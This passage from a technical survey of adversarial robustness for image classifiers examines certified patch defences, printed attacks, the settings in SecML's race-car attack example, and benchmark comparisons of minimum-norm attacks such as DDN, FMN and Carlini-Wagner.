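| VOT-CrossCert | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

The PatchCleanser figures come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which used a different vision transformer from the other rows, so small differences mean little. MRCert's low 15.6% is a worst-case figure. Under the actual attack on 500 images, MRCert certified the correct label for 24.8% of the images that fooled the undefended network, while PatchCURE certified none.

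Lyu and colleagues report a much higher certified accuracy of 75.5% for their defence, CertMask, which needs only one mask at a time. It places the masks so that at least k of them hide any patch, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If the predicted labels for the masked images disagree and some class appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common class.

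CertMask's proofs show that the masks cover every patch position often enough, but not that this voting rule then gives the right answer. Suppose six masks hide the patch and yield the correct label, and the attacker designs the patch so that the network also classifies one of the other masked images correctly. The correct class now appears seven times. If no class appears exactly six times, the rule returns the majority class, which may well be the attacker's. Until someone closes this gap, the 75.5% isn't comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. CertMask's formula also gives 1,176 masks for a 2% patch, so it isn't necessarily faster than 666 passes.

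Guaranteeing a warning is easier than guaranteeing a correct label. If the network gives an image the same label under every mask, applied one at a time, any patch that changes the label must also cause a disagreement, which the system can report. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) extends this guarantee to some images whose labels disagree under masking. With one setting, the method's certified accuracy on ImageNet and two other datasets was only 0.5 to 5.8 points below ordinary accuracy. Whoever deploys such a defence still has to decide what the system does after a warning.

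Certificates also depend on the assumed shape of the region. A certificate for squares of 32 by 32 pixels does not cover a region of 20 by 70, which is too wide to fit inside the square.

### From the screen to a printed object

A digital attack sets each pixel value exactly, but a printed patch reaches the classifier only after a printer has reproduced its colours and a camera has photographed it with varying lighting, distance, angle and focus. Software may then crop and resize the photograph. A digital success rate accounts only for the variations that the experiment simulates. A one-pixel shift defeated the single-image LaVAN patches, which suggests that an attack optimised for one fixed photograph can be very fragile.

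Printing and photographing an adversarial image can undo the attack. Xu and colleagues printed six ImageNet images, photographed the printouts with a phone, and classified the photographs with a ResNet-50. The network classified five of the six unaltered images correctly, both as files and as photographs. After an untargeted PGD attack that changed each value by at most 4/255, it classified none of the files correctly but three of the photographs. This contradicts Melis and colleagues, who cited earlier work in 2017 to argue that the artefacts from printing and photographing are irrelevant.

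Xu and colleagues then let the attack compute its loss on photographs of the actual printouts. At the same limit, the network now misclassified all six photographs but classified three of the digital files correctly. A digital test can therefore underestimate a printed attack as well as overestimate it. However, the test used only six images, and these attacks changed the whole picture slightly instead of replacing one region.

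Brown and colleagues printed a patch as a sticker. VGG-16 classified a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, but as "toaster" with 99% confidence when the patch was beside it. The patch also had some effect on a phone app whose classifier they hadn't used to train the patch, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

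## What happens when the three attacks are run on one photograph?

Melis and colleagues attacked a single photograph of a race car with Carlini-Wagner, PGD, and PGD confined to the license plate. All three attacks got the photograph classified as "tiger", the target class. They published the example to show that their library, SecML, can run attacks written for one neural-network framework (TensorFlow) on networks written in another (PyTorch). The code is public, so readers can check what each setting did, and some settings did not do what their names suggest.

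The classifier is ResNet-18 with its standard ImageNet weights. SecML's tutorial notebook resizes and crops the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels before attacking it, so the attacks produce a picture of that size rather than a full-size photograph. The notebook makes normalisation part of the classifier, so the attacks work on pixel values between 0 and 1.

### The settings

Each attack had 50 iterations, and Melis and colleagues adjusted the step sizes so that it would converge in that time.

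| Setting | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | PGD-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the l2 norm | none, but c = 0.4 weighs the gap against distance | 1.875227 | 5,000 |
| Step size | 0.005 (Adam's learning rate) | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Confidence parameter κ | 1,000,000 | not used | not used |
| Values of c tried | 1 | not used | not used |
| Pixels that can change | all | all | rows 140–159, columns 10–79 |

Melis and colleagues set PGD's l2 budget to 1.875227 because Carlini-Wagner, run with c = 0.4, had produced a perturbation of about that norm. Spread evenly, a perturbation of this size would change each value by about 1.2 grey levels.

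In the notebook's PGD settings, `eps` is the tolerance of the stopping rule (here 0.000001), not the perturbation budget ε, which is `dmax`.

### Carlini-Wagner with a κ it cannot reach

The Carlini-Wagner code comes from CleverHans, an older attack library. Melis and colleagues changed most of CleverHans' default settings.

| Setting | Default | Race-car example |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0 | 1,000,000 |
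| First value of c | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Values of c tried | 5 | 1 |
| Iterations per value of c | 1,000 | 50 |
| Learning rate | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Early stopping | on | off |

No image gives tiger a lead of a million logits, so the cut-off in the loss never applies. The attack therefore minimises

‖δ‖₂² + 0.4 · gap(x + δ) + 400,000

where the last term is c times κ and has no effect on the direction of any step. At a minimum, the pull of the distance term and the pull of the gap cancel. If no pixel is stuck at 0 or 1, this gives

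‖gradient of the gap‖₂ = 2 · 1.875 / 0.4 ≈ 9.4

This is the slope at the final image, provided the attack converged. If the gap were also linear, the slope would have been 9.4 all the way from the original photograph, and the attack would have lowered the gap by 9.4 × 1.875 ≈ 17.6 logits. If the gap started at 12, as in the earlier examples, tiger would end up 5.6 logits ahead. The paper doesn't give the actual starting gap.

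The example uses the default learning rate, although CleverHans' documentation recommends a larger one when there are few iterations. This probably didn't hinder the attack, because at the default rate Adam's first step can already produce a perturbation with a norm of 0.97, about half the final size.

Turning off early stopping probably mattered more. In the linear case, the whole attack lowers the loss by only about 3.5, from a starting value of roughly 400,000. That is less than one part in 100,000, so a stopping rule based on relative improvement could end the run almost immediately.

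### A failed attack that still returns a tiger

When κ is set to a million, every image fails the Carlini-Wagner code's success test, including those the network labels "tiger". CleverHans then returns the original photograph.

*Source code for secml.adv.attacks.evasion.cleverhans.c_attack_evasion_cleverhans*, by Demontis and Pintor, connects the two libraries and includes a workaround for this result. Without it, the network would still classify the returned image as a race car. The workaround records every image on which the attack evaluates the network. When the attack finishes, the workaround checks whether the returned image is within 0.000001 of the starting point. If so, SecML discards that image and uses the last recorded one instead. A comment explains that some attacks, such as Carlini-Wagner, return the initial point when they don't meet their condition.

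SecML 0.10 lacks the workaround. Its code, Demontis's *Source code for secml.adv.attacks.evasion.c_attack_evasion_cleverhans*, returns whatever CleverHans produces, so the same settings would return the unaltered photograph. That version also does not record the intermediate images.

Taking the last image works well enough if the loss keeps falling, because the last image is then also the best. If the attack finds a good image and then moves to a worse one, taking the last image misses the better one.

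It also makes it essential to use a single value of c. With the default of five values, every attempt would have failed the test, and a search that multiplies c by 10 after each failure would have tried 0.4, 4, 40, 400 and 4,000. The last recorded image would come from c = 4,000, where the penalty on distance is negligible. In 50 Adam steps of 0.005, that run could produce a norm of nearly 50.

The notebook for version 0.15 may need a small fix before its Carlini-Wagner option runs. It still passes the number of input values and the number of classes as settings, which version 0.10 required. The newer code forwards both to CleverHans, which does not list either as an accepted setting for this attack. The notebook runs PGD-patch by default, so the mismatch is easy to miss.

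### Which PGD does the notebook run?

SecML has a plain PGD attack, `e-pgd`, and one with the line search described earlier, `e-pgd-ls`. The notebook uses `e-pgd` for both the whole image and the license plate. The name meant the same in version 0.10. *Source code for secml.adv.attacks.evasion.c_attack_evasion_pgd*, by Biggio, Demontis and Melis, describes that version's attack as using "a standard projected gradient solver". The notebook therefore uses no line search, although the paper describes PGD with line search as more efficient.

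The plain solver also differs from the PGD iteration described earlier because it doesn't normalise the gradient. In Biggio and Demontis's *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.c_optimizer_pgd*, the solver multiplies the raw gradient by the step size, subtracts the result from the image, rescales the perturbation if it exceeds the budget, and then clips the pixel values.

This explains how a step size of 0.01 can be enough. Fifty normalised steps of 0.01 would move the image by 0.5 at most, about a quarter of the way to the edge of the budget. With a gradient of norm 9.4, each raw step is about 0.094 long. The image can then reach the edge in 20 steps, and 50 steps total 4.7, or 2.5 times the budget, which happens to match the common rule for choosing a step size. However, this calculation uses the gradient norm at Carlini-Wagner's final image, and the norm near the original photograph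 may be quite different.

The value 0.01 suits this network and photograph but may not suit others, because the length of a raw step depends on the scale of the logits. In the line-search attack, the same number would set the resolution of Biggio's search.

The plain solver returns the recorded image with the lowest logit gap. An indexing error leaves the last recorded image out of the comparison, and the code never evaluates the result of the final step, so the last two of the 50 steps can't contribute. This makes almost no difference if the attack has converged. Version 0.9 had a more serious fault. Biggio and Demontis's code returned one of the last images whether or not it was the best, much as the PGD code in several other libraries did.

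PGD needs few queries here. The plain attack inherits its loss from the line-search class, which computes the gradients of the two logits in the gap separately (Biggio, Demontis and Melis, *Source code for secml.adv.attacks.evasion.c_attack_evasion_pgd_ls*). Each iteration so takes at least two forward and two backward passes, or 200 queries for the whole run. The AttackBench comparison allowed ten times as many.

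The same class also contains the second start described earlier, which begins from another photograph. The current notebook turns it off. An older version, SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet (Advanced)*, leaves it on, but its dataset contains only the race car, so the attack has no tiger to start from.

### The license plate

In the notebook, PGD-patch changes only the pixels inside a 20-by-70 rectangle. The l2 norm of any change to these 1,400 pixels is at most about 65, so the bound of 5,000 has no effect, and the paper describes the perturbation of the plate as unbounded.

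The step size is 80 times larger than for the whole image. Suppose again that the gradient has norm 9.4, and that it is spread evenly over the picture. The part inside the plate then has norm 1.57, which gives these figures:

| Step size | Length of one step inside the plate | Length of 50 steps | Fall in the gap if it is linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.8 | 1.2 logits |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 63 | 98 logits |

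With the smaller step size, the attack would run out of iterations long before the tiger logit reached that of the original class. With the larger one, it would take about nine steps to narrow the gap by 17.6 logits, the same reduction Carlini-Wagner made over the whole image in the linear case. By then the root-mean-square change inside the plate would be around 44 grey levels. The loss doesn't reward stopping there, so the attack continues until it runs out of iterations or the loss stops changing.

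The 98 logits are not a prediction, because pixels that reach 0 or 1 can't go any further and the gradient changes direction along the way. But the table shows why a step size that works for the whole image can be useless for a small region when the code uses raw gradients.

Melis and colleagues don't report the norm of the plate's perturbation. Readers can't judge it from the notebook's picture of a perturbation either, because the code stretches the changes to fill the whole range of brightness, so a change of one grey level can look as large as a change of a hundred.

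### The loss and confidence plots

For all three attacks, the paper plots the loss and the probabilities of "race car" and "tiger" against the number of iterations. The loss and the probability of "race car" fall, while the probability of "tiger" rises. Melis and colleagues found these plots particularly useful for tuning the step size and the number of iterations, and for checking convergence.

Each loss was scaled linearly to between 0 and 1 so that all three would fit in one plot. The scaling preserves the shape of each curve, so the plot still shows whether a loss levelled off, but not at what value. An attack that lowered the gap from 12 to 11 and failed could have the same curve as one that lowered it from 12 to −6 and succeeded. The confidence plot shows whether an attack succeeded, but it can't distinguish a comfortable lead for the target class from an enormous one.

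The comparison between Carlini-Wagner and PGD depends on the missing final logit gaps. With κ too large to reach and equal norms, both attacks have the same best solution, as explained earlier, so the gaps would have shown which attack came closer to it.

The PGD curves that a user draws with the notebook always end at their lowest point, because the solver deletes everything recorded after the best image. If the attack reached its best image at iteration 20 and then fluctuated for 30 more, the plot would stop at 20 and not show the fluctuation. A curve much shorter than 50 iterations means that either this happened or the attack converged early.

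For Carlini-Wagner, the notebook can draw only the confidence plot, because SecML doesn't store that attack's loss while it runs. SecML can calculate the loss afterwards from the recorded images, but the user has to add that step.

### Integrated gradients

Melis and colleagues also examined which pixels account for the tiger score after the attack on the plate. They used integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. It starts from a baseline image b, usually black, and follows the straight line from there to the image x. Each pixel value gets the attribution

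(xᵢ − bᵢ) · average of ∂z_t/∂xᵢ along the line

where z_t is the target's logit. The attributions of all the values add up to z_t(x) − z_t(b), the difference between the tiger logits of the two images.

The method averages gradients because the gradient at the image alone can be misleading. Suppose a score depends on one pixel value v, rising as 10v until v = 0.5 and then staying at 5. At v = 0.9 the gradient is zero, so the pixel seems irrelevant. But the average slope from 0 to 0.9 is 5/0.9 ≈ 5.6, so the attribution is 0.9 × 5.6 = 5, the whole score. The gradient can also be zero for a patch that dominates a classifier.

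The notebook averages the gradient over 750 points on the line, up from 500 in the older notebook. Each point takes a forward and a backward pass, so the explanation uses about 1,500 queries, probably several times as many as the attack.

The most relevant pixels in the resulting map lie around the license plate. Melis and colleagues conclude that such a map can reveal a possible manipulation. This seems reasonable, since a person who sees that the evidence for "tiger" comes from a license plate has good cause to be suspicious. The method didn't guarantee this concentration, because with a black baseline the rest of the car could have stood out too. If the baseline were the original photograph, every pixel outside the plate would have an attribution of zero by construction.

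Still, the paper is not quite right that the map shows the pixels "used by the DNN to classify this image as a tiger". The notebook takes the absolute value of each attribution and keeps the largest of the three colour channels, so a pixel that lowered the tiger score looks the same as one that raised it. The map also covers only the tiger logit, while the attack minimises a difference between two logits, so changes that worked purely by lowering the "race car" logit don't appear. Without a map of the unaltered photograph, one can't tell how much the plate would have stood out without the attack.

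### How much can one photograph show?

The example proves that ResNet-18 gives the label "tiger" to at least one image within an l2 distance of 1.9 of this race car photograph, and that changing only the license plate can also produce that label. One photograph is enough to prove both claims but not to estimate a success rate, and Melis and colleagues don't give one.

The example is also a poor comparison of the attacks. PGD's budget came from Carlini-Wagner's result, so the example can't show which of the two needs the smaller perturbation. PGD-patch had no effective budget. Melis and colleagues tuned the step sizes on the same photograph they reported, so the same settings might fail on another photograph, especially with raw gradients.

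The notebook also classifies the attacked image before rounding it to 8-bit values, and it doesn't test whether rounding changes the label. Rounding probably wouldn't, since these attacks push the image well past the decision boundary.

### SecML and its successor

Melis and colleagues released SecML as open source in August 2019, after more than five years of work, and report over 700 users. Most attack libraries then focused almost entirely on test-time attacks against deep networks. SecML also covers older classifiers, such as support vector machines and random forests, and poisoning attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

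SecML's most useful feature for understanding an attack is the record its attack classes keep of the sequence of images, the loss at each one, and the number of function and gradient evaluations. If a user attacks several images in one call, the record covers only the last, so plotting convergence for each image requires attacking them one at a time.

SecML users no longer depend on CleverHans for Carlini-Wagner. SecML's latest documentation also lists versions of Carlini-Wagner, PGD and several other attacks from Foolbox, another attack library.

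SecML-Torch, the successor for PyTorch, has reached version 1.2.1. Its own PGD, in *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd*, has separate components for the starting point, the constraints and gradient processing. SecML-Torch can also run AdvLib's PGD, and *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_pgd* includes options for random starts and restarts, with cross-entropy as the default loss. Anyone repeating the race-car example in SecML-Torch should choose the loss deliberately and retune the step size, because 0.01 and 0.8 make sense only for raw gradients of the logit gap.

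## Which attacks find the smallest changes today, and what do they show about current classifiers?

Most of the computation in a Carlini-Wagner attack goes into searching for the trade-off constant c, because each value of c needs a new optimisation run. Later minimum-norm attacks need only one run. Some drop c and adjust the size of the perturbation directly, while others keep a constant like c and correct it during the run.

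### DDN: shrink after a success, grow after a failure

In Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), the attack by Rony and colleagues, the gradient determines only the direction of the perturbation, and a separate rule sets its norm ε. For a target class t, the attack starts from the original image with δ = 0 and ε = 1, then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy loss for class t at the current image, and replace δ with δ − α · g/‖g‖₂.
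2. If the classifier outputs t for the current image, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂, so that its norm is exactly ε.
4. Clip x + δ to between 0 and 1 and round it to 8-bit values. The result is the new current image.

The attack returns the closest image that the classifier labelled t. The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run, and γ is 0.05. With this γ, 100 successes in a row would shrink the norm from 1 to about 0.006, small enough to find an image where a single value has changed by one grey level.

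PGD rescales the perturbation only when it exceeds the budget, but DDN rescales it at every step, so the perturbed image, before clipping, always lies on the surface of a sphere around the original. DDN doesn't add a distance term to the loss, so cross-entropy doesn't cause the problems it causes in Carlini-Wagner.

In the linear race-car example, the boundary was 1.5 away. Nine increases take ε from 1 to 1.551, where the label becomes tiger. The next image, at 1.474, fails, and the one after that succeeds at 1.547. Each such pair of steps multiplies the norm by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful images get slowly closer to the boundary. After 35 iterations, the closest successful image is at 1.502.

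Rony and colleagues compared DDN with Carlini-Wagner on Inception v3. The table gives mean norms over successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%. The running times are for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images.

| Attack | Untargeted | Running time | Average over 100 targets | Hardest of 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, one c, 100 iterations | 0.99 | 5 minutes | 1.77 (96.7%) | 2.30 (66.2%) |
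| Carlini-Wagner, 9 values of c, up to 10,000 iterations each | 0.47 | 35 hours | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 0.38 (99.6%) | 10 minutes | 1.03 (99.98%) | 1.71 (99.5%) |
| DDN, 300 iterations | 0.37 | 30 minutes | 0.90 | 1.36 |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 0.36 | 99 minutes | 0.84 | 1.22 |

The untargeted comparison is direct, and DDN found smaller changes than Carlini-Wagner with a small fraction of the computation. The targeted comparison is weaker because the figures for the full Carlini-Wagner attack come from the 2017 paper, which used other images. When Rony and colleagues ran both targeted attacks themselves on smaller datasets, DDN's changes were slightly larger on average, with norms of 1.951 against 1.948 for Carlini-Wagner on MNIST, and 0.287 against 0.280 on CIFAR-10.

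DDN might still have done better in a new targeted run on ImageNet, since Carlini-Wagner's untargeted result was also worse in this repetition than in the 2017 paper. The experiments leave little doubt that DDN is much faster, but they don't establish how much smaller its targeted perturbations are.

### FMN: estimate the distance first

DDN works only for the l2 norm. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to l0, l1 and l∞. Its attack, FMN, uses the logit gap as its loss instead of cross-entropy and rescales the perturbation only when its norm exceeds ε.

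FMN also needs no starting value for ε. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary from the linear approximation:

ε = ‖δ‖₂ + gap(x + δ)/‖g‖₂

where g is the gradient of the gap. For the race car, with a gap of 12 and a gradient of norm 8, the first estimate is already 1.5. After the first success, FMN shrinks and grows ε as DDN does, but by a factor that fades over the K iterations of the run:

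γₖ = γ_K + ½ · (γ₀ − γ_K) · (1 + cos(πk/K))

γ starts at γ₀ = 0.05 and ends at 0.0001, so the norm swings around the boundary by 5% at first and by 0.01% at the end. FMN can also start from an image of the target class. It then runs ten steps of binary search along the line between that image and the original to find a point near the boundary.

Pintor and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons of these attacks in the targeted setting, using three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the median l2 norm after 1,000 queries. The first three columns of results are for attacks tuned separately on each image, and the last three are for attacks that used the same settings across the whole dataset.

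| Network trained on | Carlini-Wagner, per image | DDN, per image | FMN, per image | Carlini-Wagner, one setting | DDN, one setting | FMN, one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ attacks | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.36 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| l∞ attacks and extra images | 1.27 | 1.29 | 1.21 | 2.90 | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| l2 attacks | 1.38 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.40 | 1.38 |

The three attacks find perturbations within 7% of each other in size when their settings are tuned for each image, but Carlini-Wagner's are 12% to 127% larger than FMN's when each attack uses one setting for all images. So Carlini-Wagner's objective is still competitive, and the attack's weakness is that it has to find a good c for each image. With 250 iterations per value of c, it could try only about four values in 1,000 queries.

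FMN doesn't always beat DDN. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, the median norm of targeted perturbations was 1.85 for FMN and 1.33 for DDN, even with tuning for each image. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN's first steps.

APGD_min, the minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD by Scionis and colleagues, borrows its changing budget from FMN.

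### ALMA and PDGD: correct the constant during the run

The other route keeps a penalty on the logit gap but treats its weight, here called λ, as a second unknown. In simplified form, the attack looks for a balance point of

‖δ‖₂² + λ · gap(x + δ)

where δ makes the sum as small as possible and λ makes it as large as possible. *PDPGD* (2021) describes this as a game between two players, one choosing the perturbation and the other the weight, and updates both together. The method for l2 is called primal-dual gradient descent, or PDGD.

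The derivative of the sum with respect to λ is the gap. While race car leads, the gap is positive and λ rises, which pushes the image harder towards tiger. Once tiger leads, the gap is negative and λ falls, which lets the perturbation shrink.

In the linear example, the best distance for a given λ is 4λ, so the gap is 12 − 32λ. If λ starts at 0 and each update adds 0.01 times the gap, its next values are 0.12, 0.20 and 0.26. After 12 updates it is within 1% of 0.375, the threshold Carlini-Wagner searches for with nine separate runs. This calculation assumes the image settles after each change of λ. A real attack updates both the image and λ at once, so they can circle the balance point before reaching it.

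ALMA, the attack in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, uses the same kind of multiplier but adds a further penalty for failing to change the label. Adding such a penalty is standard in constrained optimisation, and it makes the multiplier fluctuate less.

### Where does Carlini-Wagner rank now?

Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks in AttackBench, with default settings and at most 2,000 queries per image. They used five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks: an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks. Their score, optimality, compares the area under an attack's robustness curve with the area for a reference that takes the smallest perturbation any attack found for each image:

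optimality = (a · ε₀ − attack's area) / (a · ε₀ − reference area)

Here a is the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the budget at which the reference fools the network on every image. Suppose a network classifies two images correctly, and the smallest known distances are 1 and 2, so ε₀ = 2. The reference then has an area of 1.5 up to ε₀. An attack that finds distances of 1.2 and 3 has an area of 1.6, so its optimality is (2 − 1.6)/(2 − 1.5) = 80%.

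Attacks that score near 100% can still differ considerably in perturbation size. If the smallest known distance is 0.3 for a typical image and ε₀ is 3 because of the hardest image, an attack whose perturbations are 20% larger than the smallest known still scores about 98%.

DDN ranked first for l2 on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, its average of 92.9% tied with Auto-PGD's, just ahead of PDGD (91.7%) and FMN (90.8%). On ImageNet, a version of Auto-PGD that tries several target classes came second with 98.1%. Carlini-Wagner wasn't in the ImageNet top five. Cinà and colleagues ran only nine l2 implementations on ImageNet, after dropping some that did poorly on CIFAR-10.

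Their CIFAR-10 results, which cover 42 l2 implementations per network, give a more exact ranking. The table shows optimality for the best attack on each network and for the best and worst library versions of Carlini-Wagner.

| CIFAR-10 network | Best attack | Best Carlini-Wagner | Its place | Worst Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Targeted Auto-PGD, 98.9% | 96.0% | 16th | 65.3% |
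| Certified defence | DDN, 88.7% | 60.3% | 22nd | 44.0% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | DDN, 98.0% | 95.2% | 9th | 44.8% |
| k-winners-take-all | Auto-PGD, 95.8% | 79.0% | 14th | 58.0% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | ALMA, 98.4% | 95.5% | 13th | 68.8% |

Carlini-Wagner nearly matches the best attack on three of the networks but falls far behind on the other two. One of those two is k-winners-take-all, whose noisy gradients have also made other attacks less effective. Carlini-Wagner's score also depends heavily on which library's implementation is used. On the third network, CleverHans' version scored 95.2% and Torchattacks' 44.8%.

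The query limit puts Carlini-Wagner at a disadvantage. With nine values of c and 10,000 iterations each, it can use 180,000 queries, 90 times as many as AttackBench allows. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would do with unlimited time.

At least one entry in the detailed results is implausible. Torchattacks' Auto-PGD has a score of 66.2% on the undefended network, with one forward pass, no backward passes and a success rate of 5.2%. These numbers can't all describe the same run, because an attack that computes no gradients and almost always fails can't get two-thirds of the way to the optimum.

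### One attack, two libraries, a gap of 60 points

On ImageNet, the Auto-PGD implementation in the library AdvLib scored 95.9% under l2, while the original code scored 36.2%. Under l∞, the scores were 97% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original code used cross-entropy as its loss, while AdvLib defaults to the difference of logits ratio (DLR). They didn't run either version with the other's loss.

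The loss alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. On CIFAR-10, the original code was better than AdvLib's on four of the five networks, including the undefended one (97.9% against 96.8%). Croce and Hein also found a difference of less than one percentage point between the two losses on their l2-trained ImageNet network. The cause may be some other difference between the implementations, or the way the search over budgets interacted with the original code. It will remain unknown until someone swaps the losses and repeats the test.

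Nearly all of the strongest attacks normalise the gradient or use a similar projection, and none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size. Few of them use Adam, the optimiser Carlini-Wagner relies on.

### Are several attacks better than one?

No attack in AttackBench reached 100%, so each missed some smaller perturbations that another attack found. Rony and colleagues had already seen this on an adversarially trained MNIST network. The mean norm of untargeted perturbations was 1.84 for DDN and 2.08 for Carlini-Wagner, but taking the smallest result for each image from these two and DeepFool lowered the mean to 1.69.

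Scionis and colleagues therefore looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of queries among several attacks. Their l2 candidates were DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDGD, the related PDPGD, and APGD_min with two losses. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises average optimality most per added query. It can also use queries for random restarts, or for runs aimed at one of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The table shows the resulting l2 ensembles, with restarts and targeted runs included.

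| Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| PDGD | 1,400 | 4,300 | 6,100 |
| APGD_min with DLR | 1,100 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| APGD_min with cross-entropy | 500 | 900 | 1,100 |

The algorithm gives DDN no queries, although DDN was the best single l2 attack in AttackBench. The algorithm allocates queries by how much an attack improves on the others, so DDN presumably finds much the same perturbations as ALMA and PDGD. DDN also had no random restarts in this pool, whereas most of PDGD's queries go to restarts and targeted runs.

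Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. With 4,000 queries, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of the 13. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network trained against l0 attacks, where AutoAttack scored 99.99% and even the largest ensemble scored 99.95%.

This comparison favours the ensembles somewhat, because the reference distances come from the same pool of attacks. AutoAttack also returns a result for only one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct its curve from about ten budgets.

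Accuracy at a fixed budget avoids both problems. At the standard l2 budgets, the ensembles lowered accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack on all 13 networks. With 12,000 queries, they lowered it by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, with a difference of about 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and about 2.9 on ImageNet.

On ImageNet, however, AutoAttack used less computation. It stops attacking an image once it succeeds, and it used between 372 and 3,231 queries per image on the five test networks. On most of the CIFAR-10 networks it used around 6,000 to 7,000, and the 4,000-query ensemble was at least as strong there with less computation. The ensemble lost this advantage under l∞, where even with 12,000 queries it matched or beat AutoAttack's accuracy figure on only 5 of the 13 networks.

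Neither study ranks attacks by how well they reach a chosen class. Cinà and colleagues ran only untargeted attacks, and Scionis and colleagues count any misclassification as a success, even when they aim an attack at a target class. Anyone choosing a targeted attack has to rely on older and smaller comparisons, such as those by Rony and colleagues and by Pintor and colleagues. Those comparisons support DDN and FMN as strong choices, but they don't include PDGD or APGD_min.

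### How much change do ImageNet classifiers withstand?

Undefended networks fail at very small norms. Pintor and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, the network in the race-car example, with an l2 limit of 0.15. FMN succeeded on 65.8% of images and PGD on 61.7%. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by a tenth of a grey level, so saving the image as an 8-bit file could erase much of it. The success rates may also include the photographs that ResNet-18 misclassifies without any attack, about 30% of the total.

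Adversarially trained networks withstand much larger changes. The table shows the share of 1,000 ImageNet images that each of ten such networks still classified correctly under attack, with an l2 budget of 3.0 or an l∞ budget of 4/255. Scionis and colleagues label the networks I1 to I10. "Ensemble" means the ensemble with 12,000 queries for that norm.

| Network | l2, AutoAttack | l2, ensemble | l∞, ensemble |
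|---|---|---|---|
| I4 | 34.3% | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| I10 | 31.4% | 27.5% | 53.1% |
| I9 | 31.6% | 27.4% | 54.0% |
| I2 | 27.5% | 25.6% | 46.1% |
| I3 | 20.3% | 15.5% | 54.1% |
| I1 | 6.5% | 4.8% | 45.3% |
| I6 | 4.3% | 3.4% | 33.1% |
| I5 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 27.2% |
| I8 | 2.2% | 1.6% | 39.6% |
| I7 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 29.7% |

All ten classifiers were trained on l∞ attacks, and their accuracy under l∞ attacks poorly predicts their accuracy under l2 attacks. I1 and I2 have almost equal l∞ accuracy, but I2 still classifies five times as many images correctly under l2 attacks. I3 has the highest l∞ accuracy of the ten but only the fifth-highest l2 accuracy.

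A perturbation that changes every value by 4/255 has an l2 norm of 6.1, twice the l2 budget, so the l2 budget isn't simply larger. But an l2 attack can concentrate its changes on the values that most affect the output, and l∞ training doesn't make a network robust to such changes.

Comparing classifiers at a single budget also exaggerates some differences. At an l2 budget of 3.0, I4 resists the attack on 31 times as many images as I7. But I4 is only about 3.6 times as robust when measured by the area under the whole l2 curve, which amounts to the mean distance.

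Current methods may be able to do better than 31.3%, because the comparison includes no ImageNet network trained against l2 attacks. The network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 had such training and kept 28.3% at the same budget, but with different attacks and images.

These ten are also not the strongest networks under l∞. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list a large vision transformer, Swin-L, that classifies 79.7% of unaltered images correctly and 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255. They also list a ResNet-101 whose accuracy is 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD but 42.2% under AutoAttack, which shows that testing with a single attack can overstate a network's robustness.

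A network can be robust to small changes and still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues took four robust classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of them labeled differently. One might label a picture "race car" and the other "lion". Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched an individual's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the other participants' majority choice matched it about 86% of the time.

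The average is 50% by design, because when two classifiers choose different labels from the same two options, exactly one of them matches the person's choice. Still, none of the four classifiers was reliably the one that people agreed with. Testing 17 other robust classifiers gives a fairer measure, because they played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

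### Attacks bound robustness from above, certificates from below

The distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest adversarial distance. A lower bound takes a certificate, like those for patches but covering every perturbation below some l2 radius. For each image and classifier:

certified radius ≤ smallest adversarial distance ≤ distance found by an attack

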